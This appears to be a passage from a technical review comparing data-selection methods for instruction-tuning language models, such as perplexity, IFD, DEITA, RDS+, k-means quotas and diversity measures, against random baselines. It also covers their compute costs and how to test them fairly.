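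Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no p-value below 0.30. These tests add little because they appear to rank a method's scores on the different benchmarks against those of the random runs. The scores range from about 33 on IFEval to 83 on GSM8K, so a real gain of one or two points would hardly change the ranking.

Selecting long samples within clusters was a partial exception to the general result. It beat all five random runs with Llama 3, scoring 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, but with Qwen2 it was no better than the random average.

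Xia and colleagues left out external LLM judges because of the cost of rating so many samples, and they tested no reward model. Of the methods they tested, SelectIT is the closest to an LLM judge, and it never beat the random average.

### Rankings that change with the setup

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on selections of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples from four datasets. The selection methods they used were AlpaGasus's LLM ratings, the full DEITA method, IFD and choosing the longest answers.

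On length-corrected AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 samples. On Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 human-written samples, IFD was the best method at 5,000 samples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who chose a method from a 5,000-sample trial would have picked the wrong one for 10,000.

Some of that reversal is probably noise. Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 AlpacaEval instructions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Any two selections of 10,000 from Dolly must also share at least 5,000 samples, which makes large differences between methods unlikely.

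The methods' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU but competitive on a wider set of multiple-choice tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the answer that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every selection. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but the methods' scores on them were barely correlated at 1,000 samples and almost negatively correlated at 10,000. Rankings also differ between benchmarks for newer models. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), IFD beats DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but loses to it on BBH.

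In Diddee and Ippolito's most encouraging result for scores, a "strict random" baseline, which excludes every sample that any of the methods would select, did worse than the other selections in most tests. The methods therefore do identify useful samples, but an ordinary random draw also contains enough of them to compete.

A random draw can beat the full dataset, so doing so is much weaker evidence for a score than beating random selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports averages over five seeds for 10,000 samples drawn from pools of 52,000 to 100,000. Random draws beat the whole pool by 0.7 to 2.7 points for one of its two models and trailed it by 1.1 to 1.6 points for the other.

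### Selecting from millions of samples

Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 samples from their full Tülu 2 pool and another 10,000 from a random subset of 200,000, and trained Llama 2 7B on each selection. They also selected 326,000 samples, the size of the official Tülu 2 dataset. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval, AlpacaEval and two reading tests, SQuAD and TydiQA. Scores for random selection are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

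| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
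| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

All three perplexity-based methods do worse than both kinds of random selection, and their results get worse when they choose from the larger pool. A larger pool should help a good method, because it contains everything in the smaller one. But 10,000 samples are the top 5% of 200,000 and the top 0.17% of 5.8 million, so a filter that keeps extreme scores selects much stranger text from the larger pool.

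The best method, RDS+ (a version of representation-based data similarity), doesn't judge quality. It looks for samples that resemble examples of the target task:

1. Run each sample through a pretrained language model and take the list of numbers that the last layer produces at each token, *h*₁, …, *h*_L.
2. Average these lists, giving later tokens more weight because they reflect more of the text.
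3. Do the same for each target example, and measure how closely its average points in the same direction as each sample's (the cosine similarity).
4. Let the target examples take turns, each adding its most similar unused sample, until the budget is full.

The weighted average in step 2 is

$$e = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\left(h_1 + 2h_2 + 3h_3 + \dots + L\,h_L\right)$$

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving every token the same weight lowered the average score from 46.4 to 45.8, and using the instruction without its answer lowered it to 43.2.

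RDS+ uses examples from the target benchmark, which random selection, perplexity and IFD do not. For GSM8K it used eight worked problems and selected 1,250 of the 10,000 training samples for each one. For SQuAD it used 500 examples. In both 10,000-sample tests, it also built a separate training set for each benchmark. The 326,000-sample test is closer to normal practice because one model has to do every task. In that test, RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points and the official, human-curated Tülu 2 mixture by 1.4 points.

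A developer who doesn't know what users will ask could use general requests as targets, but the results are less reliable. On the Tülu 2 pool, RDS+ scored 50.4 with targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, nearly as high as with examples of the test tasks. With targets from WildChat, it scored 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. On the Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1 with examples of the test tasks but 67.3 with targets from Arena Hard, far below balanced random selection at 74.7.

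Ivison and colleagues found strong evidence against selecting by perplexity or IFD from a large mixed pool, but they didn't test LLM ratings or reward models.

### Why IFD wins on AlpacaEval and fails on SQuAD

IFD's low average hides some very good results. It had the best AlpacaEval score of all the methods when choosing from 200,000 samples.

| Test | AlpacaEval, balanced random | AlpacaEval, IFD | SQuAD, balanced random | SQuAD, IFD |
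|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from 200,000 | 33.2 | 45.9 | 80.6 | 57.9 |
| 10,000 from 5.8 million | 29.0 | 44.6 | 78.0 | 46.6 |
| 326,000 from 5.8 million | 43.2 | 57.4 | 87.9 | 17.0 |

IFD mostly selected samples from ShareGPT. Training on ShareGPT's ChatGPT conversations should teach a model to write full, conversational answers, which tend to score well on AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues also used the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length.

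In SQuAD, a model answers questions with short phrases from a passage and is scored on how many words its answer shares with the reference. Suppose the reference is "six cookies" and the model gives a 20-word explanation that includes both words. The answer contains every word of the reference, but only a tenth of its own words match, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.1) is 18%. Ivison and colleagues noticed in early tests that models often gave correct but wordy answers, so they added examples of the format to the prompt. Even with these examples, a model trained on IFD's selection may be too wordy, so its low SQuAD score doesn't necessarily mean that it understands the passages poorly.

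Selecting the highest-perplexity examples does the opposite, picking mostly FLAN data, which has very short answers. In the 200,000-sample test, the resulting model scores 77.6 on SQuAD but 4.3 on AlpacaEval. Both methods select a style of answer, and whether that style helps depends largely on the benchmark.

### What selection costs

Training takes about 6*N* operations per token for a model with *N* parameters, and scoring takes about 2*N*, because it needs no backward pass to compute how the weights should change. Let *P* be the number of samples in the pool, *D* the number selected and *L* the number of tokens per sample. With two epochs of training, as in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the ratio of the two costs is

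$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2N \cdot L \cdot P}{2 \cdot 6N \cdot L \cdot D} = \frac{P}{6D}$$

If a developer uses a 7-billion-parameter model to score a pool of 200,000 samples of 2,048 tokens each, then trains it on 10,000 of them, scoring takes 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and training takes 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Scoring therefore takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. With the same total compute, the developer could train on about 43,000 randomly selected samples.

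Scoring the pool of 5.8 million samples takes as much compute as training on 970,000. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth the extra compute only when they selected about 326,000 samples or more. Their formula counts two scoring passes over the pool where one seems sufficient, so the true break-even point may be lower.

Scoring an example with a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about as much compute as calculating its perplexity with a model of the same size. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) needs two passes, one with the instruction and one without. A 70-billion-parameter LLM judge uses ten times as much compute per token, plus the compute needed to generate its explanation.

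Rental prices lead to a similar conclusion. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that selecting from Alpaca cost $111 with IFD, $34 with DEITA and $13 with AlpaGasus's ratings, while training on all of Alpaca cost $16. For the larger WizardLM pool, they estimate $130 for DEITA and $216 for full training, so selection could save money there if training on the selected samples cost less than $86.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, give every method a fixed amount of compute, *K*, to spend on selection and training together:

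$$\max_{S \subseteq D} Q(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

*D* is again the pool, *Q*(*S*) the performance after training on the selected subset *S*, and *C* the compute each step uses. Yin and Rush trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, BBH or IFEval. They compared random selection, perplexity and LESS with two methods that use little compute to find samples similar to target examples: a small embedding model and BM25, a search formula based on shared words.

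For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the methods that need little compute gave the best results for the compute used. Perplexity and LESS did better only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model has to be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity to be worth the compute, and about 10 times as large for LESS.

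By operation count, scoring a pool by perplexity with a model the same size as the one being trained takes a third as much compute as training on the whole pool for one epoch. With a scoring model a fifth of the size, it takes a fifteenth. LESS needs gradients, so scoring with a model of equal size takes at least as much compute as a full epoch, and using a model a tenth of the size reduces that to about a tenth.

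If only training counts towards the compute budget, LESS is the best method and perplexity comes second. Leaving out the compute used for scoring is reasonable when many projects share the scores, but LESS had to spread that compute over 20 target tasks before it beat the methods that need less. Using a smaller model to score the data may be a more practical way to reduce compute. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, RDS+ averaged 61.9 across eight trained models when a 1.5-billion-parameter model selected the data and 63.0 when Llama 2 7B did.

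### A well-balanced pool

RDS+ lost its advantage in a later test on a newer pool. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, selected 70,000 of the 2 million samples used to tune Ling 2.0, an Ant Group model family. They trained a 16-billion-parameter base model on each selection and averaged five runs on GSM8K, MMLU, BBH and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

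| Selection | Average |
|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 |
| Middle perplexity | 81.87 |
| Longest answers | 74.24 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 |
| RDS+ with whitening | 83.96 |
| Whole pool | 83.25 |

RDS+ ties with random selection here, and at 100,000 samples it is 0.3 points behind. Ling 2.0's developers had already balanced this pool across tasks, so a random draw contains plenty of maths, code and reasoning. The Tülu 2 pool was mostly Open Orca, so a targeted method had much more imbalance to correct. Choosing the longest answers, a strong baseline in some earlier tests, does badly here and loses 21 points on BBH.

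Shu and colleagues argue that the embeddings are redundant. When they kept only the sign of each number in the pool's embeddings, GSM8K accuracy hardly changed (87.7%, compared with 87.6% for the full embeddings). To address this, they whiten the embeddings, shifting and rescaling them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then keep only the most important dimensions. This prevents a few dominant dimensions from determining which samples look similar.

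Whitening's lead of 1.4 points over random selection is probably somewhat inflated. Shu and colleagues tried keeping 512 and 1,024 dimensions and reported whichever scored better. They also describe the targets as test examples. If these are the benchmarks' own questions, the method has an advantage that a developer couldn't count on.

### Mixing high scores with random samples

A developer can also select high-scoring samples for part of the dataset and random samples for the rest. If 5,000 of 10,000 samples are random, a group that makes up 2% of the pool still contributes about 100, even if none of its samples score high enough to be selected otherwise.

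Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, tested a half-and-half mix. Their score relies on a symmetry between training and target examples. If *η* is the learning rate, one training step on sample *x* reduces the loss on target example *z* by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(x) \rangle$$

Swapping *x* and *z* leaves this product unchanged. The method therefore trains briefly on the targets and checks how much the loss on each sample changes, instead of training on each sample and checking the targets. Before that, it trains the model on 4,096 random samples, and the random half of the final selection comes from that set.

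Jain and colleagues tried five combinations of pool and target with Llama 3 8B, selecting up to 8,192 samples and averaging ten runs. Mixing random samples with high-scoring ones gave a lower test loss than high-scoring samples alone in three combinations and a higher loss in the other two. They explain that the score estimates how much a sample adds to a random training set. The estimate may no longer hold in a set of only high-scoring samples, because many of those samples could be redundant. But each random sample replaces one with a higher score.

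This score is not perplexity, an LLM rating or a reward-model score, and the test measured loss, not benchmark results. The argument applies most directly to scores that compare samples with a target or with the current model. With a judge or reward model, mixing would mainly preserve variety and limit the damage from biased scores.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test repeats both the random baseline and the method under test, with new random draws as well as new training seeds. These two sources of variation can differ a lot in size. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which studies pretraining data, reports them separately for random selection from one dataset. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.26 points across draws and 0.41 across training seeds. In a 3.3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.45 across draws and 0.09 across seeds, so repeating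 only the training would have missed most of the variation.

The number of runs needed to detect a gain over random selection depends on the size of the gain. Xia and colleagues' random runs had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.9 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly 4 to 14 runs of each method, but most comparisons in this field use one.

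The baselines should also use the same information as the method. If the sources are known, the test should include sampling balanced across sources as well as uniform sampling. If a method uses target examples, it should also beat a low-compute search such as BM25 that uses the same examples. Otherwise, the result may only show that having target examples helps.

Equal numbers of samples don't guarantee equal training, because one selection can contain twice as many tokens as another. For a fair test, researchers should report token counts and compare methods at both the same training budget and the same total compute. Matching the training budget shows whether the score finds better data, while matching total compute shows whether the improvement justifies the compute spent on scoring. Researchers should also fix the settings on separate validation data before running the final benchmarks,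 and repeat the comparison on several pools and budgets.

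## Clustering, alone and combined with scores

Clustering lets a developer decide how many samples of each kind to train on, but it can't separate good answers from bad ones, because "Six cookies each." and "Seven cookies each." have almost the same embedding. A score can rank those two answers, but fifty copies of a good sample all get the same high score.

### What a quota changes

The simplest way to use clusters is to draw from each one at random, in proportion to its size. On average, this gives the same mix as a random draw from the whole pool, but it removes the chance variation in how many samples come from each cluster. If a pool of 196,000 samples has 512 clusters and the budget is 10,000, a random draw takes an average of 19.5 samples from a cluster of average size, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A proportional quota takes 19 or 20. With 2,048 clusters of equal size, a random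 draw would miss only about 13 of them. Proportional quotas should therefore help a little at most.

With equal quotas, a cluster with 1% of the pool supplies as many samples as one with 10%. This helps if the pool is full of repetitive material and hurts if the small clusters are mostly junk.

### k-means and k-center

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of selecting data once, before training. They selected 10,000 samples from WizardLM and 5,000 from Alpaca, and trained Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows averages over the same six benchmarks they used to evaluate their loop.

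| Selection | WizardLM | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| k-center | 42.7 | 38.2 |
| Random | 43.8 | 39.9 |
| k-means, samples closest to each centre | 44.6 | 41.3 |
| DEITA | 45.0 | 40.9 |
| k-means, random draw within clusters | 45.2 | 41.5 |
| QDIT | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| kMQ | 46.2 | 42.2 |

QDIT adds samples one at a time, favouring those that have a high quality score and resemble parts of the pool that the selection doesn't yet cover.

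K-center did worse than random selection on both pools. A single outlier can determine the value of its objective. K-means instead sums squared distances over all samples, so an outlier at distance 10 contributes 100, while 990 ordinary samples at distance 1 together contribute 990.

K-center also differs from k-means in that it selects the centres themselves as training data. The usual algorithm starts from one sample and repeatedly adds the sample furthest from everything chosen so far. If a pool has 990 ordinary samples close together and 10 garbled ones, each far from everything else, k-center with a budget of 20 takes all 10 garbled samples, which then make up half the training set. K-means with proportional quotas would take 0.2 of them on average.

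The measured losses of 1.1 and 1.7 points aren't much larger than the sampling error, and about three quarters of the loss on Alpaca comes from HumanEval. If the outlier explanation is right, k-center should recover once the garbled samples are removed. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They combined WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, removed anomalous samples and selected 10,000 with each method, using no quality scores. They repeated each selection at least three times for Llama 3 and twice for Qwen. The table shows the sum of each model's standardised scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so only the differences between totals are meaningful.

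| Selection | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| k-means, equal quotas | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| k-center | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| QDIT's coverage rule | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Near-duplicate filter | 1.05 | 1.35 |

Here k-center matches k-means on one model and beats every other method on the second. That fits the outlier explanation, since unusual samples in a clean pool may be useful. However, LLM judges graded these models, while Yu and colleagues used checkable answers.

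### From random draws to kMQ

On WizardLM, the average score rises from 43.8 with random selection to 45.2 with random draws from clusters and 46.2 with kMQ, which adds quality scores to the quotas. Yu and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the quality of individual samples. The total gain of 2.4 points is convincing, but the steps of 1.4 and 1.0 points are both within the noise.

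The 1.4-point gain from random selection to clustering is also inflated. For random draws from clusters, Yu and colleagues report the number of clusters that scored best on the test benchmarks, whereas plain random selection had only one setting. If they tried eight equally good numbers of clusters, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, the best score would be about 1.0 point too high on average, which would account for most of the gain.

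Other tests of clustering alone also show small gains or none. *From Quantity to Quality* sampled from k-means clusters without using a score, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained on random samples. Wu, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, took the samples closest to the cluster centres and beat random selection by 0.7 to 1.0 points on three models. Clustering rarely hurts and takes little compute compared with an LLM judge, but alone it doesn't seem to provide most of the gain that good selection can achieve.

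### The number of clusters

Yu and colleagues ran kMQ on WizardLM with eight different numbers of clusters. The averages below come from the six benchmark scores in each row. (For 8,192 clusters the paper prints 43.0, but the scores average 44.0.)

| Clusters | Samples per cluster | Selected per cluster | Silhouette score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,063 | 156 | 0.174 | 44.3 |
| 128 | 1,531 | 78 | 0.156 | 43.9 |
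| 256 | 766 | 39 | 0.141 | 43.5 |
| 512 | 383 | 20 | 0.168 | 46.4 |
| 1,024 | 191 | 10 | 0.182 | 46.6 |
| 2,048 | 96 | 5 | 0.203 | 47.7 |
| 4,096 | 48 | 2.4 | 0.200 | 44.7 |
| 8,192 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.187 | 44.0 |

The 4.2-point range is larger than kMQ's gain over random selection in the main comparison. With 64 to 256 clusters, kMQ does no better than a random draw, even though it uses quality scores. With 2,048 clusters, it scores higher than the iterative loop's 46.9, so tuning the static method's cluster count helped at least as much as adding the loop.

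The order is different on Alpaca, where 64 clusters did best (42.2) of the three numbers tried, followed by 256 (41.8) and 1,024 (40.4). Alpaca is about a quarter of the size of WizardLM, but its best number of clusters is 32 times smaller, so the best number isn't simply proportional to the size of the pool. A developer who carried 1,024 over from WizardLM would have lost most of the benefit.

Yu and colleagues propose the silhouette score as a way to choose the number before training. For one sample, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the samples in the nearest other cluster. The score is

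$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette of a clustering is the average over all samples. It runs from −1 to 1. A sample with *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.75 scores 0.20, about the highest value in the table, so even the best of these clusterings separates the samples only weakly.

Across the eight settings, the correlation between silhouette score and benchmark average is 0.56, below the roughly 0.71 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Without the 2,048-cluster run, the correlation falls to 0.34. The setting with the highest silhouette score also performs best on the benchmarks, but the 4,096-cluster setting has a silhouette score within 0.003 of the highest and scores 3.0 points lower on the benchmarks. The silhouette score is a reasonable tie-breaker, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone.

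Some of the variation between settings may come from the draw of samples and the training rather than from clustering, since each row is a single run. Going from 256 to 512 clusters raised the average by 2.9 points after the two previous doublings had slightly lowered it, and there is no obvious reason why clustering would cause this.

Later studies found much less sensitivity to the number of clusters. Pandia and colleagues set this number equal to the budget, or about one sample per cluster, and accuracy stayed stable with fewer clusters at a budget of 25%. *ClusterUCB* (2025) tested 10 to 200 clusters and found that 10 was too few, but results changed little from 50 upwards. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports stable results on programming data. The last two studies cluster samples by their effect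 on the model's weights instead of by their embeddings, so they don't show that kMQ would be equally stable.

### Does a cluster's average describe its members?

Yu and colleagues' loop relies on a few scored samples to represent each cluster. To check how quality varies between clusters, they had a reward model score the samples from 0 to 1. As they increased the number of clusters, a larger share had an average score below 0.3.

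That result has opposite implications for the loop and for kMQ. Small clusters separate bad samples from good ones, so a low average score is better evidence about the rest of the cluster, and the loop can cut that cluster's weight. But kMQ fixes each cluster's quota by size and uses quality scores only to choose samples within a cluster. Suppose a tenth of the samples in a pool are bad and score 1, while the rest score 4. If good and bad samples share one cluster, the chance of drawing a bad one is 0.1 / (0.1 + 3.6), or 2.7%. If the bad samples form their own cluster, the quota raises that chance to 10%, the same as in a random draw.

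Rounding can make this worse by over-representing small clusters. With 8,192 clusters, the proportional share of a cluster of three odd samples is 0.15 of a place. If every cluster gets at least one place, that cluster gets more than six times its share. This could be why the average falls again above 2,048 clusters.

For the loop, smaller clusters have a cost of their own, because each average rests on fewer scores. The quality of samples varies partly between clusters and partly within them. If the variance within clusters is σ²_w and the loop has scored *m* samples from each, the expected squared error when it uses the average to predict an unseen sample is

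$$\sigma_w^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Suppose the total variance is 1, and the variance within clusters is 0.90 with 64 clusters, 0.75 with 512 and 0.60 with 2,048. Scoring 3,333 samples in a first round gives about 52, 6.5 and 1.6 scored samples per cluster, so using the cluster average for each sample gives errors of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.97. Using the pool's overall average for every sample would give an error of 1. In this example 512 clusters work best, but even then the cluster average removes only 13% of the error.

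A cluster's average score also doesn't show how much its samples vary. If one cluster's samples all score 0.6 and another's are evenly split between 0.2 and 1.0, the averages are equal, but only the second contains excellent samples. *ClusterUCB* treats the choice of cluster as a bandit problem and looks for the samples with the most influence on a target task. Tracking only each cluster's mean influence worked better than drawing at random but far worse than estimating the whole distribution.

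### Measuring diversity

Methods that select for variety need a definition of it, and the definitions differ. Yang and colleagues computed 11 existing measures on 53 training sets of 10,000 samples each, trained Llama 3 8B on each set, and correlated each measure with the benchmark results. They repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B on 25 sets. The table shows the average of the ordinary and rank correlations for some of the measures.

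| Measure | What is high when | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | few words repeat | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | no sample has a close neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Total distance | samples are far apart overall | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | see below | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | samples spread evenly over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | see below | 0.97 | 0.90 |

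Facility location measures how close each sample in the pool is to its nearest selected sample. Partition entropy is −Σ *p*_k log *p*_k, where *p*_k is the share of the selection from cluster *k*. A selection split evenly across four clusters has an entropy of 1.39, while one split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.94.

Measures that reward coverage of the pool underrate k-center's selections, because those ignore dense areas. Measures that reward distance have the opposite fault and underrate k-means. Yang and colleagues therefore designed NovelSum to combine the two. The novelty of a sample is

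$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\,\sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

and a dataset's diversity is the sum over its samples. Here *d* is the distance between two samples and π_i(*j*) is 1 for the nearest neighbour of *x*ᵢ, 2 for the next, and so on, so close neighbours count most. Fifty copies of Beth's problem have little novelty, because each has 49 neighbours at almost no distance. The density σ is high where the pool is crowded. It makes small distances count for more in areas like maths, where two similar-looking problems can require different reasoning.

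The correlation of 0.97 is partly due to the choice of datasets. Some of the 53 contain only 100 different samples, repeated to fill the budget, and others come from weaker sources such as Dolly. Almost any sensible measure should separate those from the rest. Across the five methods' average results in the earlier table, the correlation is about 0.8 for each model, which is still good but is based on only five points. Averaged over three runs, Llama 3 scored 6.47 on MT-Bench with samples added greedily by novelty, 6.33 with k-means and 6.18 with random selection.

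### Three ways to combine variety with a score

DEITA, kMQ and GraphFilter, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, combine the two in different orders.

DEITA scores first. It multiplies a quality score by a complexity score, sorts the pool by the product, and works down the list. It skips a sample if it is too similar to one already selected, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. (The published algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round and would accept only samples close to an earlier pick.)

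kMQ clusters first, gives each cluster a quota, and uses the score only within it.

GraphFilter breaks each instruction into single words, pairs and triples, and weights rare ones more heavily (TF-IDF). A sample's priority is its IFD score times the total weight of its words and phrases that no selected sample contains yet. After each pick, GraphFilter updates the priorities of the remaining samples.

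A pool of six samples with a budget of two illustrates the difference. In this example, every instruction starts with 10 units of new content. After GraphFilter picks Beth's problem, a near-copy has 0.5 units left, and a geometry problem that shares some phrases with Beth's has 7.

| Sample | Score | DEITA | kMQ, chance within cluster | GraphFilter priority after first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
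| Beth's problem | 0.9 | keep | 35% | already picked |
| Near-copy of it | 0.9 | skip | 35% | 0.45 |
| Geometry problem | 0.8 | keep | 31% | 5.6 |
| Strong letter | 0.6 | drop | 46% | 6.0 (keep) |
| Ordinary letter | 0.5 | drop | 38% | 5.0 |
| Vague letter | 0.2 | drop | 15% | 2.0 |

DEITA removes the copy but selects no letters, because every letter scores below the maths problems. This is a problem when a score favours some kinds of request for no good reason, as reward-model scores often do. kMQ always selects one sample of each kind, even if all the letters are terrible. GraphFilter can select a lower-scoring sample over a higher-scoring one if it adds enough new material.

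In Liu and colleagues' test, DEITA's near-duplicate filter raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17 on the better of two data pools. It also raised the score from 4.34 to 4.68 on the weaker pool, but another random draw from that pool had scored 4.93, so the filter may have helped only on the better one. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, kMQ beat DEITA by 1.2 points on WizardLM and 1.3 on Alpaca. Neither lead is conclusive, and kMQ with 1,024 clusters did slightly worse than DEITA on Alpaca.

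To test GraphFilter, Wu and colleagues selected 10,000 of 300,000 samples from Magpie, a dataset generated by Llama 3 70B. GraphFilter had the highest overall average on all three models they trained, beating random selection by 2.0 to 2.8 points and the next best method by 0.7 to 1.0. The three models presumably trained on the same 10,000 samples, so their results are not independent tests of the selection.

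Replacing the score shows how much the combination depends on it. These are averages for Llama 3 8B, where random selection gets 45.5.

| Score | Score alone | Score × new content |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.6 |
| IFD | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| DEITA quality | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 46.4 | 46.6 |
| Perplexity | 45.6 | 46.4 |

Only IFD adds noticeably to the new-content measure. This may be because the measure is multiplied by the score, which requires a score with a meaningful zero, and reward-model scores lack one. If the scores vary little relative to their average, the product depends almost entirely on new content. The ablation's row for phrase coverage without TF-IDF or a score exactly repeats the perplexity baseline's numbers, apparently by mistake, so it doesn't show how well phrase coverage works alone.

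GraphFilter could do badly on a noisy pool. Garbled text is full of rare phrases, and its IFD is often just below 1, so it would score high on both factors. The version of Magpie in this test had already been filtered.

Measuring new content in the instructions scored 48.0, while measuring it in the answers scored 44.7, below random selection. The best balance shifted with the budget. IFD alone did well at 1,000 and 5,000 samples, but a method that maximises the variety of topics overtook it at larger budgets. A bad example takes up a larger share of a small training set, and the top of a ranking becomes repetitive as more samples are taken from it.

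A newer method replaces phrases with learned concepts. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Beth's problem might activate features for division, food and word problems at once, whereas k-means has to put it in one cluster. In simplified form, the method selects the set *S* that maximises

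$$F(S) = \sum_{f} \left(\sum_{i \in S} \omega_i z_{if}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where *z*_if is how strongly sample *i* activates feature *f*, and ω_i grows with its quality score. Because γ is below 1, repetition earns less and less. With γ = 0.5 and equal samples, the first sample for a feature adds 1, the second 0.41 and the hundredth 0.05. The quality weight is there because rare or noisy samples can otherwise gain a lot of credit for covering unusual features.

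Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of 939,000 samples from the Tülu 3 pool. Their method had the best overall average for Qwen3 models of three sizes, ahead of random selection, DEITA, IFD and the full pool. Its gains were larger on judged benchmarks than on checkable ones. They also derived a formula in which the benefit of a training set is a constant plus one term for average quality and one for diversity. The formula assumes a single small training step, and they did not claim that their scores measure its quantities.

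### Combining several scores into one

A composite score is meant to offset the biases of its parts. Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) describes one called DataElf, which averages IFD and DEITA's quality score after converting both to percentile ranks, since the raw scores have different scales. A sample in the 90th percentile for IFD and the 50th for quality gets 70. Garbled text in the 99th percentile for IFD and the 5th for quality gets 52, so it no longer ranks near the top. Multiplying the scores would be stricter, since one low factor is enough to make the product low.

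Safactory's selection tool then clusters the pool with k-means, sets quotas by size, and takes the highest-scoring samples in each cluster. Shanghai AI Lab used it to select 9,000 samples from Alpaca with each of nine scores, including DataElf, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on them. DataElf's reported average is 98.7, against 18.1 for the full dataset, but these are not benchmark scores. They come from rescaling each benchmark so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 100. The raw results are closer:

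- On GSM8K, DataElf scored 66.7 and IFD alone, the runner-up, 62.6.
- On AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 64.3 and DEITA quality alone 64.9.
- On MT-Bench, it came first with 6.21.

The composite roughly kept the strength of each part. All nine scores went through the same clustering step, and the comparison includes no random baseline, so it can't show what the clusters contributed.

The direction of a score's bias may also depend on the data pool. Shanghai AI Lab found that DEITA's quality score favours long, well-formatted answers. Cui and colleagues found that it favours shorter samples in the Tülu 3 pool, so they added length quotas.

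*Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TMAP, a method that searches for indicator weights that suit a given model and task instead of assuming equal ones. It uses eight indicators, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training a model for every set of weights would take too much compute, so TMAP puts a few of the samples ranked highest by each set of weights into the model's prompt as examples. It then measures how well the model answers a small set of test questions. TMAP repeats this about 200 times, using earlier results to choose the next weights.

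The learned weights for GSM8K differ sharply between models:

| Indicator | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus rating | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DEITA complexity | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| IFD | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Answer length | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

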